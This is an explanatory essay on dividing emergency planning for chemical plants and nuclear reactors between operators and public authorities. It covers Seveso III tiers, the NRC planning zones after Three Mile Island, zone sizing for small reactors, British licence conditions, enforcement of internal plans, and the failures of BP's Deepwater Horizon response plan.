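# Dividing emergency planning between operators and public authorities when hazardous technologies are licensed

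## What emergency plans are and why the work is divided

An emergency plan for a hazardous site sets out who will do what in an accident, from the worker who shuts a valve to the official who tells the neighbours to stay indoors. Governments that allow chemical plants, nuclear reactors and similar installations usually want two plans for each major site, one written by the company for the site itself and one written by a public body for everyone outside it.

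If a company stores chlorine at a plant on the edge of a town, it is the plant's operator and answers to the regulator for what happens there. Under its internal plan ("on-site" in nuclear rules), its staff isolate a leaking tank, account for the people on shift and call the fire brigade. A public authority is responsible for the external plan ("off-site" in nuclear rules), which covers warnings, shelter, evacuation, traffic and hospitals in the town. A licence condition is a requirement that the operator must meet before the plant starts, or keep meeting for the plant to run lawfully. Much of the dispute over emergency planning is about which of the two plans should be a licence condition.

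European law for chemical sites divides the work in much this way. Under the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as Seveso III, the operator of every "upper-tier" site (one that holds larger quantities of dangerous substances) must write an internal plan for measures inside the site. It must also give the authorities the information they need for an external plan, which they then have two years to write. The operator of a new plant must do both a reasonable time before operation starts. Operators must consult their workers, including long-term subcontractors, on the internal plan, and the authorities must give the public an early opportunity to comment on the external plan. Each side must review and test its own plan at least every three years.

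The public authority is rarely a single office. *Emergency Response Planning for Chemical Accident Hazards* (Doherty and Wood, 2015) describes how, in Ireland, a national safety authority inspects the plants, while the local fire authority, the police and the health service handle emergency planning. Most countries in the Seveso system do not require an external plan for smaller, "lower-tier" establishments, and the local fire brigade usually covers them in its general plan for the area. Doherty and Wood also rank emergency response last, after preventing accidents and limiting their effects by technical means. It is used when the other two have failed, and good practice is to assign internal and external measures to every major accident that could happen at the site.

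### Why neither side can do the whole job

The operator knows what is in each tank and which valve isolates it, and its staff are already on site to close that valve. A fire officer who arrives twenty minutes later knows far less about the plant. But a plant manager cannot order a family out of its house, close a public road or command an ambulance service. Public officials have those powers, and they also know things about the town that the operator does not, such as how long a hospital needs to move its patients.

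The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, tested both halves of this argument. In March 1979 part of the core of one reactor melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal body that licenses American reactors, had staff at the site within hours and was in constant contact with the utility, but it took about two days to understand how serious the damage was. Its senior staff recommended an evacuation based on fragmentary and partly wrong information, and some of its officials wrongly concluded that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel would soon be able to burn or explode. If a specialist regulator had this much trouble understanding the accident, a county emergency office could hardly have directed the response inside the plant. The utility's own operators misread their instruments in the first hours despite being at the plant, but they were the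 only people who could act on the reactor.

Moving the public was a different kind of decision, one for someone who answers to the public. Pennsylvania's radiation bureau told the governor that the measured levels made no protective action necessary. On the same morning the NRC's chairman, worried about releases that might still come, recommended advising pregnant women and young children to leave. The governor gave that advice for a five-mile radius. Readings from the plant could not have settled the matter, because the officials disagreed about whether to act on the radiation already measured or on the radiation they feared. Authorities outside the plant also have to know a lot for themselves, including how much warning hospitals need. The NRC expected to give a few hours' warning of an evacuation, but hospital administrators thought they would need substantially more.

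An operator that wrote both plans would have to tell the town how bad an accident might be, which is awkward for a company that wants to be a welcome neighbour. People who tried to interest local officials near Three Mile Island in emergency planning met apathy, partly because the utility and the regulator had both encouraged the belief that an accident reaching far beyond the site was too unlikely to worry about. There is also a legal obstacle, because even an off-site plan written by the company needs public officials to carry it out. American rules let a utility submit its own off-site plan when state or local governments refuse to take part, but under *§ 50.47 Emergency plans*, the NRC's regulation on reactor emergency plans, the NRC may then presume that state and local officials would generally follow the utility's plan in a real emergency.

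Giving all the planning to the public authority fails for the opposite reasons. Its staff would be writing instructions for equipment they do not run, and the operator could treat any faults in the plan as the government's problem. Public bodies can also have bad incentives. Before 1979, the NRC gave emergency planning a low priority, partly because it did not want to raise public concern about nuclear safety.

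Dividing the work can leave gaps between the two plans. Some of the written plans for Three Mile Island used different systems for classifying accidents and different guidelines for notifying officials, because nobody had coordinated them. The plant's plan did not require the utility to notify state or local health authorities. A regime that divides the planning therefore has to add duties that connect the two plans. Current American rules require the reactor's operator to alert state and local responders, who rely on the operator's information when they choose their minimum first steps.

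### The accidents that produced the rules

The European regime takes its name from Seveso, a town in northern Italy. In July 1976 a nearby chemical plant released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic compound, over the surrounding communities. The first Seveso Directive followed in 1982, and Doherty and Wood write that emergency planning has been an essential part of the regime since then.

The accident at Three Mile Island was the turning point in the United States. Until then, the NRC had licensed reactors without requiring a state emergency plan. A state could submit a plan voluntarily and receive a letter of concurrence, under guidelines that had no legal force. Pennsylvania had no such letter when the accident happened, and none of the communities within five miles of the plant had an emergency plan. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island recommended that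 no utility should receive an operating licence for a new plant until the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had reviewed and approved the state's plan. On 7 December 1979 the President decided that FEMA would lead off-site planning and response, as FEMA and the NRC recorded in a later memorandum.

The NRC changed its rules in August 1980, and its rationale became the standard case for tying emergency plans to licences. Cutchin (1980), a lawyer for the NRC staff, sent the new text to a licensing board within days of its publication. The commissioners had until then relied on careful siting and on safety features built into the plant. They now concluded that these were not enough by themselves, and that operators and governments also had to be able to protect people during an accident. They had also learned that trouble inside a plant changes how state and local bodies behave even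 when little radiation escapes. They therefore reasoned that the NRC could not do its statutory job unless it knew, before licensing a reactor, that means existed to assess an accident and to notify and protect the public.

In December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people in the surrounding neighbourhoods. The disaster pushed the American chemical industry into local emergency planning. In 1986, Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, under which companies disclose the hazardous chemicals they hold and local committees write emergency plans for the area.

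### What a missing plan does to permission to operate

These histories produced regimes that have similar written rules but differ considerably in what happens when a plan is missing or poor.

American nuclear law has the strictest arrangement. Under the NRC's regulation, a reactor gets no initial operating licence until the NRC finds "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency. The finding covers both the operator's plan, which the NRC assesses, and the state and local governments' plans, which FEMA assesses. In licensing proceedings, FEMA's conclusion is a rebuttable presumption, meaning that it stands unless someone shows that it is wrong. The 1980 rule also covered reactors already running. If the NRC found serious deficiencies and nobody corrected them within four months, it would decide whether to shut the reactor down or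 take other enforcement action.

The rule is more flexible than this suggests. An applicant with deficient plans can argue that the deficiencies do not matter much for its plant, that it has compensating measures, or that there are other compelling reasons to let the plant operate. Loading fuel and testing at up to 5 percent of rated power require a finding only on the on-site plan, and renewing a licence requires no new finding. The off-site requirements also do not apply if the area where planners prepare for an airborne release lies within the site boundary. That exception has mattered more since the NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) introduced a scalable method for sizing this area around small and novel reactors. In *NRC's Risky Rule Change Ignores History*, Lyman (2023) called the change reckless because it lets the NRC license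 new reactors without off-site plans.

On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed opening performance-based emergency planning to all reactor types, with planning zones fitted to each design. Performance-based planning judges operators by how well they respond in drills and exercises. The proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (NRC, 2026), would keep the reasonable-assurance test. The NRC's chairman hopes to bring a final rule to the commission around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026).

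Seveso III, by contrast, is a European Union directive rather than a licence. It requires member states to impose duties on operators and authorities, and it backs the operators' duties with a power to stop them from operating. Under Article 19 (*Prohibition of use*), member states must prohibit the use of an establishment, or any part of it, if the operator's measures for preventing and mitigating major accidents are "seriously deficient". They may also do so if the operator has missed the deadline for required information. The operator can appeal. Article 19 has no equivalent for a late or missing external plan, and the two-year deadline for that plan runs only from when the operator hands over its information. Under the directive, the chlorine plant can therefore open on time with a sound internal plan while the town's plan is still a draft, although national law may be stricter. The authority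 may even decide, with reasons and in view of the operator's safety report, that the site needs no external plan.

In the loosest arrangement, planning is required or recommended, but permission to operate does not depend on it. State plans for American reactors had this status before 1980. The local committees' plans under the 1986 Act have it too, since a chemical plant does not lose its right to run because the committee has written a poor plan. One regime can mix the types. Under Seveso III, the power to prohibit operation applies to the operator's share of the work. The authority also has a duty to do its share, but the plant's permission does not depend on it.

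The strict version makes a company's permission depend on work that the company does not control. Several people who commented on the American rule in 1980 complained that it would therefore give state and local governments a veto over nuclear plants. In the text that Cutchin circulated, the commissioners accepted that inaction by those governments might restrict some reactors, and compared this with the control those governments already had through zoning and land-use laws. But they acknowledged that zoning is generally a one-time decision about a site, whereas emergency planning needs a commitment that state and local officials renew periodically.

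### What the split takes for granted

All of these arrangements rest on assumptions that rarely need stating for a chemical plant or a reactor. The first is that the site is fixed. Plans can be divided into "internal" and "external" because the site has a fence and it is clear which authority is responsible for the town outside it. This division would work badly for a moving tanker, and the European Union left the transport of dangerous substances by road, rail, water and air outside Seveso III.

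This division of work also assumes a single operator who has all the relevant information and controls all the equipment. That assumption already fits industrial estates poorly, because a fire at one company's site can set off an accident at another's. Some European countries plan for these "domino" accidents, and the NRC's 2023 rule includes an analysis of hazards from facilities next to a small reactor.

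Planners also assume that harm decreases with distance, because a plume thins as it spreads. This lets them draw a boundary and prepare the people inside it. For American power reactors, the boundary is generally about 10 miles from the plant for exposure to the plume and about 50 miles for contaminated food and water.

Finally, they assume that an accident strikes one place at a time. The American standards call for arrangements to request and use outside assistance, but a neighboring county can send fire engines only if it does not need them itself. A fault in software that runs in thousands of places might cause accidents in so many of them at once that no neighboring county could help.

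## Deciding which accidents to plan for and how far from the site

The planning basis is the set of accidents that emergency plans must be able to handle. It largely determines the planning zone, the area in which officials prepare for sheltering, evacuation and other protective actions. The ten-mile radius of the zone around an American reactor, for example, results from several judgements about which accidents to plan for.

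For the chlorine plant, the operator would list the ways chlorine could escape, from a cracked hose to a split tank, and estimate for each how much gas would get out, how fast, and how far the wind would carry it. Someone must then decide what level of harm calls for action, because a concentration that makes people cough reaches much further than one that kills them. The planner would draw that distance on a map and adjust the line to follow roads and district boundaries that police would recognise. The regulator also has to match the amount of planning to the hazard, since a site with one small tank does not need an evacuation plan for the whole town.

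The size of the emergency planning area depends on the modelling, but also on which accidents planners consider and what level of harm they set as the threshold. Either choice can move the boundary by miles, and neither is purely technical.

### Seveso's tiers and the summation rule

The European Union's Seveso III directive sets operators' duties by the quantity of dangerous substances on site, before anyone models an accident. Annex I lists dangerous substances and hazard categories, with two threshold quantities for each. A site that reaches the smaller quantity is lower-tier, and one that reaches the larger is upper-tier. Operators in both tiers must notify the authorities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. An upper-tier operator must also write a safety report and the internal plan.

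The thresholds apply to the whole establishment, so an operator cannot escape them by splitting its stock between tanks. It also has to add different substances together. For each substance it divides the amount on site by the upper-tier threshold, and if the fractions add up to 1 or more, the site is upper-tier. Suppose a site holds 15 tonnes of chlorine and 100 tonnes of anhydrous ammonia:

| Substance | Amount on site | Lower-tier threshold | Upper-tier threshold | Fraction of upper-tier threshold |
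|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 15 t | 10 t | 25 t | 15/25 = 0.6 |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 100 t | 50 t | 200 t | 100/200 = 0.5 |
| Total | | | | 1.1 |

Chlorine or ammonia alone would make the site lower-tier, but together they make it upper-tier. The operator does the sum separately for health hazards, physical hazards such as fire and explosion, and environmental hazards, and a total of 1 in any group is enough. Chlorine and ammonia are both toxic when inhaled, so they count together in the health group. The operator may ignore a substance if the site holds no more than 2 percent of the threshold for it and keeps it where it could not start a major accident elsewhere on the site.

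This test is crude. It ignores a site's surroundings, so a site with 24 tonnes of chlorine beside a school is lower-tier while one with 26 tonnes in empty country is upper-tier. Adding the quantities together also treats two tanks as a single hazard, even if no plausible accident would make both leak. The test's advantage is that an inspector can check it from an inventory, without arguing about wind speeds or failure rates.

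The local analysis comes afterwards, in the upper-tier operator's safety report, which describes the site's surroundings, identifies possible major accidents, analyses their risks and sets out measures for limiting their consequences. The directive sets no common radius or level of harm for external plans, so European countries can draw quite different planning areas around similar plants.

### Why ten miles, and why fifty

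American reactor rules start with two planning zones, one extending 10 miles from the reactor for exposure to the radioactive plume and one extending 50 miles for contamination of food and water. Under the *Emergency plans* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, the exact shape of each zone depends on population, terrain, access roads and jurisdictional boundaries.

A joint task force of the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed these distances in December 1978, three months before the accident at Three Mile Island, and the NRC's commissioners endorsed the approach in October 1979. Planning became a condition of a licence because of the accident, but the accident did not determine the size of the zones.

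The task force declined to plan around a single worst accident. As the NRC's *Public Protective Actions During a General Emergency* (2025) recounts, it chose a full spectrum of accidents and their consequences, "tempered by probability considerations". It compared the resulting doses with the EPA's protective action guides, the projected doses at which the EPA recommends a particular action. For evacuation or sheltering the guide is 1 to 5 rem. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose, and the average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from natural and medical sources.)

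The task force based the ten-mile distance on several comparisons. Beyond ten miles, doses would not exceed the guides in accidents that a plant's safety systems are designed to withstand, or in most core melts. The worst core melts could produce doses above the guides farther out, but those doses would generally not be immediately life-threatening. The task force also expected that detailed preparation within ten miles would give officials a base for extending the response farther out.

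The fifty-mile zone is meant for a slower danger, eating or drinking contaminated food. Radioactive iodine settles on grass, cows eat the grass, and children drink the milk. Officials have time to test food and keep it off the market if it is contaminated, and the NRC describes the problem as one of weeks to months. The task force reasoned that much of the radioactive material would have settled within fifty miles and that shifting winds would dilute the rest. It judged that the food guides were about as likely to be exceeded at fifty miles as the plume guides were at ten.

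The planning basis also determines how quickly people must act. A 1975 reactor safety study included accidents in which a release could begin within 30 minutes, so American operators must be able to notify state and local governments within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. The NRC now thinks there would usually be more time, because its newer accident studies show slower and smaller releases.

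### Shrinking the zone to the site boundary

The task force had large water-cooled reactors in mind. A small reactor holds less radioactive material, and the NRC expects accidents in small and novel designs to develop more slowly and release less. The NRC based its 2023 performance-based rule, 10 CFR 50.160, on this reasoning. The rule covers small modular reactors, reactors that do not use ordinary water as coolant, and certain nuclear facilities that do not generate power. Under the rule, a small modular reactor is one that produces less than 1,000 megawatts of heat.

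An applicant under this rule calculates its own zone, which is the area that meets two criteria. The projected dose to the public there must exceed 1 rem over 96 hours, taking into account how likely the accidents are, what they would release and when, and the weather. People there must also need "predetermined, prompt protective measures", meaning actions that officials have settled in advance and take without waiting for measurements. If no area beyond the site boundary meets both criteria, the zone can end there.

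If the emergency planning zone extends beyond the site boundary, the operator's plan must describe the arrangements with federal, state, local and tribal governments, protective measures for the public, estimated evacuation times, the means of warning people, and exercises with off-site organisations. A plan whose zone ends at the boundary does not need these items. The operator must still classify and control the accident, protect its own staff, notify off-site responders, and recommend protective actions to the authorities when conditions call for them. It must also train outside crews who may come to the site and have ways to keep people from consuming contaminated food and water.

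The public authority still has to protect the town, but the NRC no longer checks whether the authority has a radiological plan. For facilities without off-site zones, the NRC considers general emergency plans and an ordinary local response enough to manage the radiation risk.

The NRC approved a method for sizing the emergency planning zone around a small reactor designed by the American company NuScale. World Nuclear News's *US regulator approves methodology for SMR emergency planning* reports that the method could shrink the zone at a planned plant to the site boundary.

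The idea drew objections before it became a rule. According to Public News Service's *Proposed Emergency Plan Exemption for New Nuclear Designs Raises Concerns* (2020), one NRC commissioner called it a radical departure from past practice, and FEMA was concerned about losing its role in evaluating evacuation plans. Timothy Judson, then director of the campaign group Nuclear Information and Resource Service, pointed out that NuScale's Idaho project would put twelve reactors in one building. Together they would be larger than many operating commercial reactors.

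Like the reasoning behind Seveso's summation rule, Judson's argument is that neighbours are exposed to everything on the site. Its weight depends on whether the reactors could fail together. Twelve independent accidents on the same day are hardly worth planning for, but an earthquake could disable equipment that all twelve reactors share. An analysis of a single reactor would not cover this kind of common-cause failure, in which one fault makes many units fail together.

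### What the NRC changed and proposed in 2025 and 2026

The NRC has since moved towards flexible zones for all reactors. In March 2026 it amended its emergency rules to cover Part 53, a new licensing route for commercial reactors of any technology. Licence holders under Part 53 may choose between the older planning rules and performance-based ones.

Besides opening that choice to every power reactor, the NRC's July 2026 proposal would change the zones. The plume zone would generally have a radius of about 2 to 10 miles. A facility licensed for less than 300 megawatts of heat could set it at the site boundary without extensive analysis, and any applicant could ask for a case-by-case decision. The fifty-mile zone would disappear, and plans would instead describe how to protect food and water wherever necessary. Applicants would describe how they had coordinated with state, local and tribal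 governments instead of submitting those governments' response plans.

The case for smaller zones rests partly on better evidence about accidents, including the slower releases in the NRC's newer studies, and partly on a different view of which harm the zone is for. The proposal would focus the zone on places where people could receive acute doses, high enough to make them ill soon after exposure. It encourages officials to decide how to deal with the added long-term risk of cancer during the accident, using the information they have then. The NRC regards this as consistent with the original basis for the zones. But the task force also used the EPA's much lower dose guides, and a planner who gives those less weight will draw a smaller zone for the same reactor.

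The 1-rem figure would remain as a level below which an applicant can show that it needs no zone. The NRC stresses that it is not a limit, and that doses beyond the zone may exceed it in some accidents. It also warns against reading the calculations too precisely. For doses below 25 rem, normal variability in the results can move the calculated distance by kilometres, which could exceed the full radius of a zone smaller than 2 miles. This is a reasonable argument for round numbers, but it also means that a calculated 1-rem line just inside the fence provides little assurance about doses at the nearest houses outside it.

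The proposal compares its zones with those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which recommends immediate precautionary action within 3 to 5 kilometres of the largest reactors and 0.5 to 3 kilometres of smaller ones. The comparison omits a second zone in the IAEA guidance, reaching 15 to 30 kilometres from the largest reactors, where authorities prepare urgent actions such as evacuation and sheltering.

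The NRC published all of this as a proposal. According to the NRC, the executive order behind it called for final rules within 18 months, or by late November 2026. The chairman's timetable could run past that date.

### Who draws the line

In the United States, the federal rule sets the default distance, the applicant does any calculation, and the NRC approves the result. Under the July 2026 proposal, an operator would need the agreement of state, local and tribal authorities before applying to change an existing zone, while an applicant for a new reactor would only have to consult them.

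In Great Britain, the Radiation (Emergency Preparedness and Public Information) Regulations 2019 make the local authority responsible for setting the boundary of the detailed emergency planning zone, where it must be ready to act quickly. The operator first evaluates its hazards, assesses what an accident could do outside the site, and sends the authority a consequences report recommending a minimum distance for the zone. The authority can extend the zone to suit local geography, to avoid dividing a community, or to include vulnerable people just outside the recommended area, but it cannot make the zone smaller. Before 2019, the national regulator set these zones.

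This arrangement fairly closely matches what each side knows, since it is the council that knows when a proposed boundary splits a housing estate or stops short of a care home. The minimum distance is the weak point, because few councils employ anyone who could challenge an operator's estimate of a radioactive release. A low estimate could pass into the public plan unless the national regulator checks the operator's assessment.

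### How much to plan for very unlikely accidents

Thomas McKenna argued in a 2020 petition to the NRC that its emergency rules could cause more deaths than they prevent. Evacuation is dangerous for frail people, and long displacement is worse. McKenna estimated that moving people in a representative severe emergency could cause 12 times as many deaths among the public as the radiation would, and 15 times as many among elderly residents of care homes. He also estimated that moving people because projected doses exceeded the EPA's guides would cause 24 to 600 times as many deaths as it prevented.

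In July 2025 the NRC agreed to consider his petition in its rulemaking. The agency said the deaths were difficult to estimate and denied that its guidance would lead to excessive evacuations. But its own study of displaced populations supported his general claim that prolonged displacement can kill more people than the radiation. His ratios need careful reading because recent NRC models predict essentially no immediate radiation deaths and only a very small increase in the risk of fatal cancer, so even a modest number of evacuation deaths produces a very large ratio. If the models understate the release, the true ratio is lower.

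Opponents of the petition cited Chernobyl and Fukushima and wanted planning to start from a worst case, in which the core melts through the reactor vessel and the containment building. One commenter calculated that a serious meltdown with widespread contamination had happened every seven years on average. The NRC answered that a worldwide count of past accidents does not predict the risk at a particular American plant, because designs differ and operators have made improvements after each accident. It had already refused, in 2014, to enlarge its emergency planning zones in response to Chernobyl and Fukushima.

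The NRC is probably right that the worldwide average is a poor forecast for any one plant, but its own models also have gaps. The NRC acknowledges that the accident studies it relies on left out accidents in spent fuel pools, where plants store used fuel. Emergency planning is also supposed to protect the public even if the engineers were wrong about the plant. If their accident analysis also sets the size of the zone, one mistake can weaken both the reactor's safety case and the public's protection. The siting part of the NRC's 2026 proposal would guard against a similar problem by having applicants calculate the consequences of an accident without counting any measures that reduce them, because an earthquake could defeat every safety control at once.

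McKenna's evidence is much stronger against automatically evacuating a large area than against planning for that area, since officials can plan to keep people indoors, or to take measurements first and move only those who need to go. There is also some evidence that responders can improvise. The NRC's studies found that both planned and unplanned evacuations moved people to safety and saved lives, although they did not follow the health of people who stayed away for a long time.

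Regulators can vary the depth of planning instead of choosing between a full plan and none. The British rules add an outline planning zone beyond the detailed one, for accidents that are more severe and less likely, and require less preparation there. In 2022 the NRC proposed a similar approach for closed reactors, with four levels of emergency planning that would step down as the used fuel cooled, moved into dry storage and left the site.

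## Making operation conditional on the operator's internal plan

Once planners have settled which accidents to prepare for, the operator has to write down what its own staff would do in each. A regulator that makes this internal plan a condition of running the plant has to decide whether to check that the plan exists, that it would work if people followed it, or that the people on site could follow it.

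### What the plan must contain

Part 1 of Annex IV to the European Union's Seveso III directive lists seven items that every internal plan must cover. The right-hand column below gives hypothetical examples of how the chlorine plant's operator might meet each one.

| Required content | A possible answer at the chlorine plant |
|---|---|
| Who may start the emergency procedures, and who takes charge of the response on site | Any shift supervisor may start them, and the duty manager takes charge |
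| Who deals with the authority responsible for the external plan | The safety manager, or a deputy |
| For foreseeable events that could bring about a major accident, the action to control them and limit the harm, with the equipment and resources available | For a leaking tank: isolate it, pump the contents into a spare tank and run water curtains downwind |
| How to limit the risk to people on site, including warnings and what people should do on hearing one | A siren, then a walk across the wind to an indoor assembly point |
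| How to give early warning to the authority that starts the external plan, what the first message contains and how more detail follows | A call naming the substance, the tank and the wind direction, then regular updates |
| Where necessary, training for staff, coordinated as appropriate with outside emergency services | Yearly practice in breathing apparatus, some of it with the town's fire crews |
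| Help with the response outside the site | Gas detectors and a chlorine specialist for the fire brigade |

Three of the seven items (the liaison officer, the early warning and the help outside the site) support the external plan. Because an operator knows little in the first minutes, the early-warning item calls for a short first message with agreed contents and leaves the detail for later.

Article 12 of the European Union directive requires operators to put the internal plan into effect without delay when a major accident occurs, or when an uncontrolled event occurs that could reasonably be expected to lead to one. If the pressure in a chlorine tank is climbing out of control, for example, the supervisor must start the plan without waiting for the tank to split. An existing plant must also have its plan ready before any modification that changes its inventory of dangerous substances.

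The list sets no numerical requirements, such as a response time, minimum crew or stock of equipment. A single figure would hardly suit both a small warehouse and a refinery, but without any figures an operator could write something true under all seven headings and still have a plan that nobody could use.

### Existence, adequacy and implementation

Suppose the chlorine plant's plan provides for two workers in breathing apparatus to close a valve within ten minutes of an alarm. An inspector can establish that the plan exists by asking for a copy. To judge whether it is adequate, the inspector has to work out how much chlorine would escape in ten minutes and whether closing that valve would stop the likely leaks. To judge whether the operator can carry it out, the inspector has to check that two trained workers would be on shift with air in their cylinders, even at three o'clock on a Sunday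 morning.

An operator's internal plan may stay adequate until somebody alters the plant, but the operator can lose the ability to carry it out within a week if two people resign.

American reactor law explicitly separates adequacy from implementation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the NRC assesses whether the applicant's on-site plans are adequate and whether there is reasonable assurance that they can be implemented. Its sixteen planning standards cover both the content of the written plan, such as an unambiguous definition of each shift's emergency duties, and the resources in place, such as adequate staffing at all times and emergency equipment that the operator keeps in working order. Since a new plant has no operating record, part of the finding is a forecast. For example, the standard on exercises is that they "are (will be)" held and that the operator corrects the deficiencies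 they reveal.

The duty continues after the NRC issues the licence. Under 10 CFR 50.54(q), as reproduced in an NRC document with proposed changes, the licence holder must "follow and maintain the effectiveness" of its plan. The NRC's slides on the rule define a reduction in effectiveness as a change in the plan that reduces the operator's capability to perform an emergency planning function, meaning a capability or resource the operator needs to prepare for or respond to an emergency. Deleting a post from the night shift may therefore reduce effectiveness, but rewording a chapter does not. In 2009 the NRC told operators to submit any plan change that needs its prior approval as a request to amend the licence.

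This definition covers only changes to the plan's text. If the two chlorine workers leave and nobody replaces them, the text stays the same, and the regulator has to rely on the broader duty to maintain the plan's effectiveness. The changes proposed in the NRC document would also have removed the comparison with the earlier plan. An operator could then have changed its plan freely, and given up any margin above the standards, as long as an analysis showed that the plan still met them. The disagreement is about whether a licence should hold an operator to the capability it had when the regulator approved its plan, or only to the legal minimum.

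### Britain's licence condition 11

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses British nuclear sites. Licence condition 11, as printed in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), requires the operator to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for any accident or emergency arising on the site. The operator must also consult every outside body whose help it counts on, rehearse the arrangements, and instruct its staff in their duties and the use of their equipment. ONR can require the operator to submit any part of the arrangements for approval. Once ONR has approved a part, the operator may not alter it without permission.

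The condition sets a goal and leaves the method to the operator. *LC 11* (2021), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR) guide for its inspectors, explains that the operator decides what is adequate and ONR adjudicates. Breaking a licence condition is an offence, and ONR can also serve an improvement notice if it finds the arrangements inadequate. ONR usually approves only the high-level plan, so that the operator can update telephone lists and instructions for particular roles without asking. For some lower-hazard sites, it may approve nothing and rely on inspection. This saves a lot of paperwork, but the details most likely to go out of date are in documents that ONR has not approved.

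The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) asks operators for evidence of what they can do. Its inspectores use "capability maps", which are long tables of abilities for operators to demonstrate, such as having enough resources for a prolonged emergency and handing over between shifts while an emergency continues. The operator fills in its claims and evidence, inspectors check a sample, and ONR rates each part of the map red, amber or green. Inspectors also usually watch a full test of the emergency arrangements every year at operating sites.

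The assessment for Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station in south-west England, shows how a regulator can test the implementation of emergency arrangements before there is a reactor. An assessor at the Office for Nuclear Regulation recommended accepting the company's proposed arrangements as adequate for granting the site licence. The company had responded satisfactorily in an exercise in which the neighbouring nuclear site declared an off-site emergency. The assessor concluded that it had also put arrangements in place for the incidents likely during early site preparation. These findings are limited evidence of how the company would handle a reactor accident, which was not yet possible. A licence that covers a site from bare ground to operation therefore needs further checks as the hazard grows.

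### The power to stop a plant that is already running

Article 19 of the EU's Seveso Directive requires authorities to prohibit a plant from operating if its measures for preventing or mitigating accidents are "seriously deficient", which in principle includes having an internal plan that nobody could carry out. Authorities must also take into account serious failures to act on an inspection report, so an operator that ignores an inspector's findings about its plan strengthens the case for closure.

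The directive does not define "seriously deficient". Domján (2021), in *Survey on Enforcement*, asked Seveso authorities in 19 European countries how they apply the term. Fifteen respondents had no specific criteria and decided case by case. Norway's authorities had an unpublished joint procedure. Romania had just put its criteria into law, which include the lack of an internal emergency plan, a plan without the minimum information, and failure to set up the site's own emergency service. According to *Seveso prohibition of use in Romania*, the operator may work on the deficiencies while a prohibition is in force and then send the authority evidence that it has fixed them.

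In some countries, a bad plan is unlikely to close a plant by itself. A Belgian respondent thought it would be very difficult to prohibit use for procedural failings alone, and wanted "a real, tangible safety problem, not just a paper problem". A German respondent relied mostly on technical faults backed by outside experts, because failings such as lack of competence are hard to prove in court. At a Hungarian fertiliser plant, inspectors found toxic gas leaking from a tank and dead birds around it, and a court upheld their order to stop using the equipment. But when the Hungarian authority tried to close another plant because it was ageing and lacked the staff and material conditions for safe operation, a court annulled the decision for lack of proof.

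Who bears the burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. An applicant for a nuclear licence cannot start operating until it has satisfied the regulator that its plan will work. A Seveso authority that wants to stop a running plant may have to convince a court that the operator's plan will not work. The shortcomings that most often make a plan unusable, such as thin staffing and poor training, are also the hardest to prove. National permits reduce this difference between the two regimes, since most of the authorities in Domján's survey reported that operators need an operating permit with conditions on hazardous substances. The threat of prohibition can also be enough to stop operations. In the Netherlands, three companies shut down parts of their plants after the authority announced that it would issue an order.

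### How inspectors judge whether staff can carry out the plan

To enforce more than paperwork, inspectors need to know what to look for in an internal plan. The Joint Research Centre's *Internal Emergency Planning* (2022) sets out common criteria covering fourteen elements of such a plan. Seveso inspectors developed the criteria with the Centre, which is the European Commission's research service. The document is guidance, not a technical standard.

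Much of the internal plan concerns staffing. The operator should fill every emergency role on every shift and have substitutes for key members, including the leader of the emergency team. It should consider where each of them might be when the alarm sounds, because a team leader at home an hour away can do little in the first ten minutes. On a small site, one person can hold several roles if the combination is practical and the person is competent in all of them. An inspector can test most of this by picking a night from last month's rota and asking who would have filled each role.

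The criteria are just as detailed about equipment. Each type of accident should have its own response card with instructions for the emergency team. Radios and telephones should still work if the accident cuts the electricity or the computer network, and alarms should be audible or visible everywhere the accident could reach. The operator should keep an inventory of emergency equipment, check its condition, and store it where staff can reach it in any situation. Windsocks also need regular checks, because people use them to decide which way to walk after a chlorine leak.

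Inspectors should also look for plans that rely too heavily on automatic systems. Even if sprinklers are supposed to put out a fire on their own, the plan should cover that fire, because the sprinklers may not start. The operator is also responsible for staying in regular contact with outside crews and reporting any change in its own plan that could affect the external one. However, it cannot expect much of their time, because local fire brigades lack the resources to join every company's exercises.

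These checks are practical, but they mostly compare the operator's performance with its own assumptions. An inspector can find out whether two workers reach the valve within ten minutes, but ten minutes may have been the wrong target. The criteria also encourage operators to remove accidents from the plan that are "not credible" or that simple operating procedures can deal with. This keeps the plan short enough to use, but it also lets an optimistic operator drop the accident it would find hardest to handle.

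### Plans that passed and then failed

On 20 April 2010 a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people and starting an oil leak that lasted almost three months. Federal regulators had approved BP's response plan for the Gulf. According to an article excerpted in *Deepwater Horizon/BP Oil Spill*, a library handout, BP had estimated the worst possible spill from the well at 162,000 barrels a day, nearly three times the actual flow. BP claimed in its plan for the whole Gulf that it could recover nearly 500,000 barrels a day with standard technology.

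On paper, BP could collect oil eight or nine times as fast as it was escaping, but responders never collected it as fast as it escaped in the weeks before BP capped the well. BP had planned for a larger spill than the one it got, but it lacked the ability to do what the plan described. The same article mentions signs that nobody had read the plan closely. The plan covered walruses, sea otters and sea lions, none of which live in the Gulf, and listed a marine biologist who had been dead for years as an emergency responder. For spill-response equipment, it gave the web address of a Japanese entertainment site.

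According to *Contingency Planning*, a commentary on the lessons of the BP spill, the US Congress had required in 1990 that plans for offshore facilities include training, testing and unannounced drills. The commentary calls for periodic full-scale tests that mobilise the ships, equipment and crews named in the plan, as well as fire drills on the rig. RSIS (2010), a school of international studies in Singapore, observed that BP had planned for such an emergency, and attributed the failure to the gap between planning and effective action.

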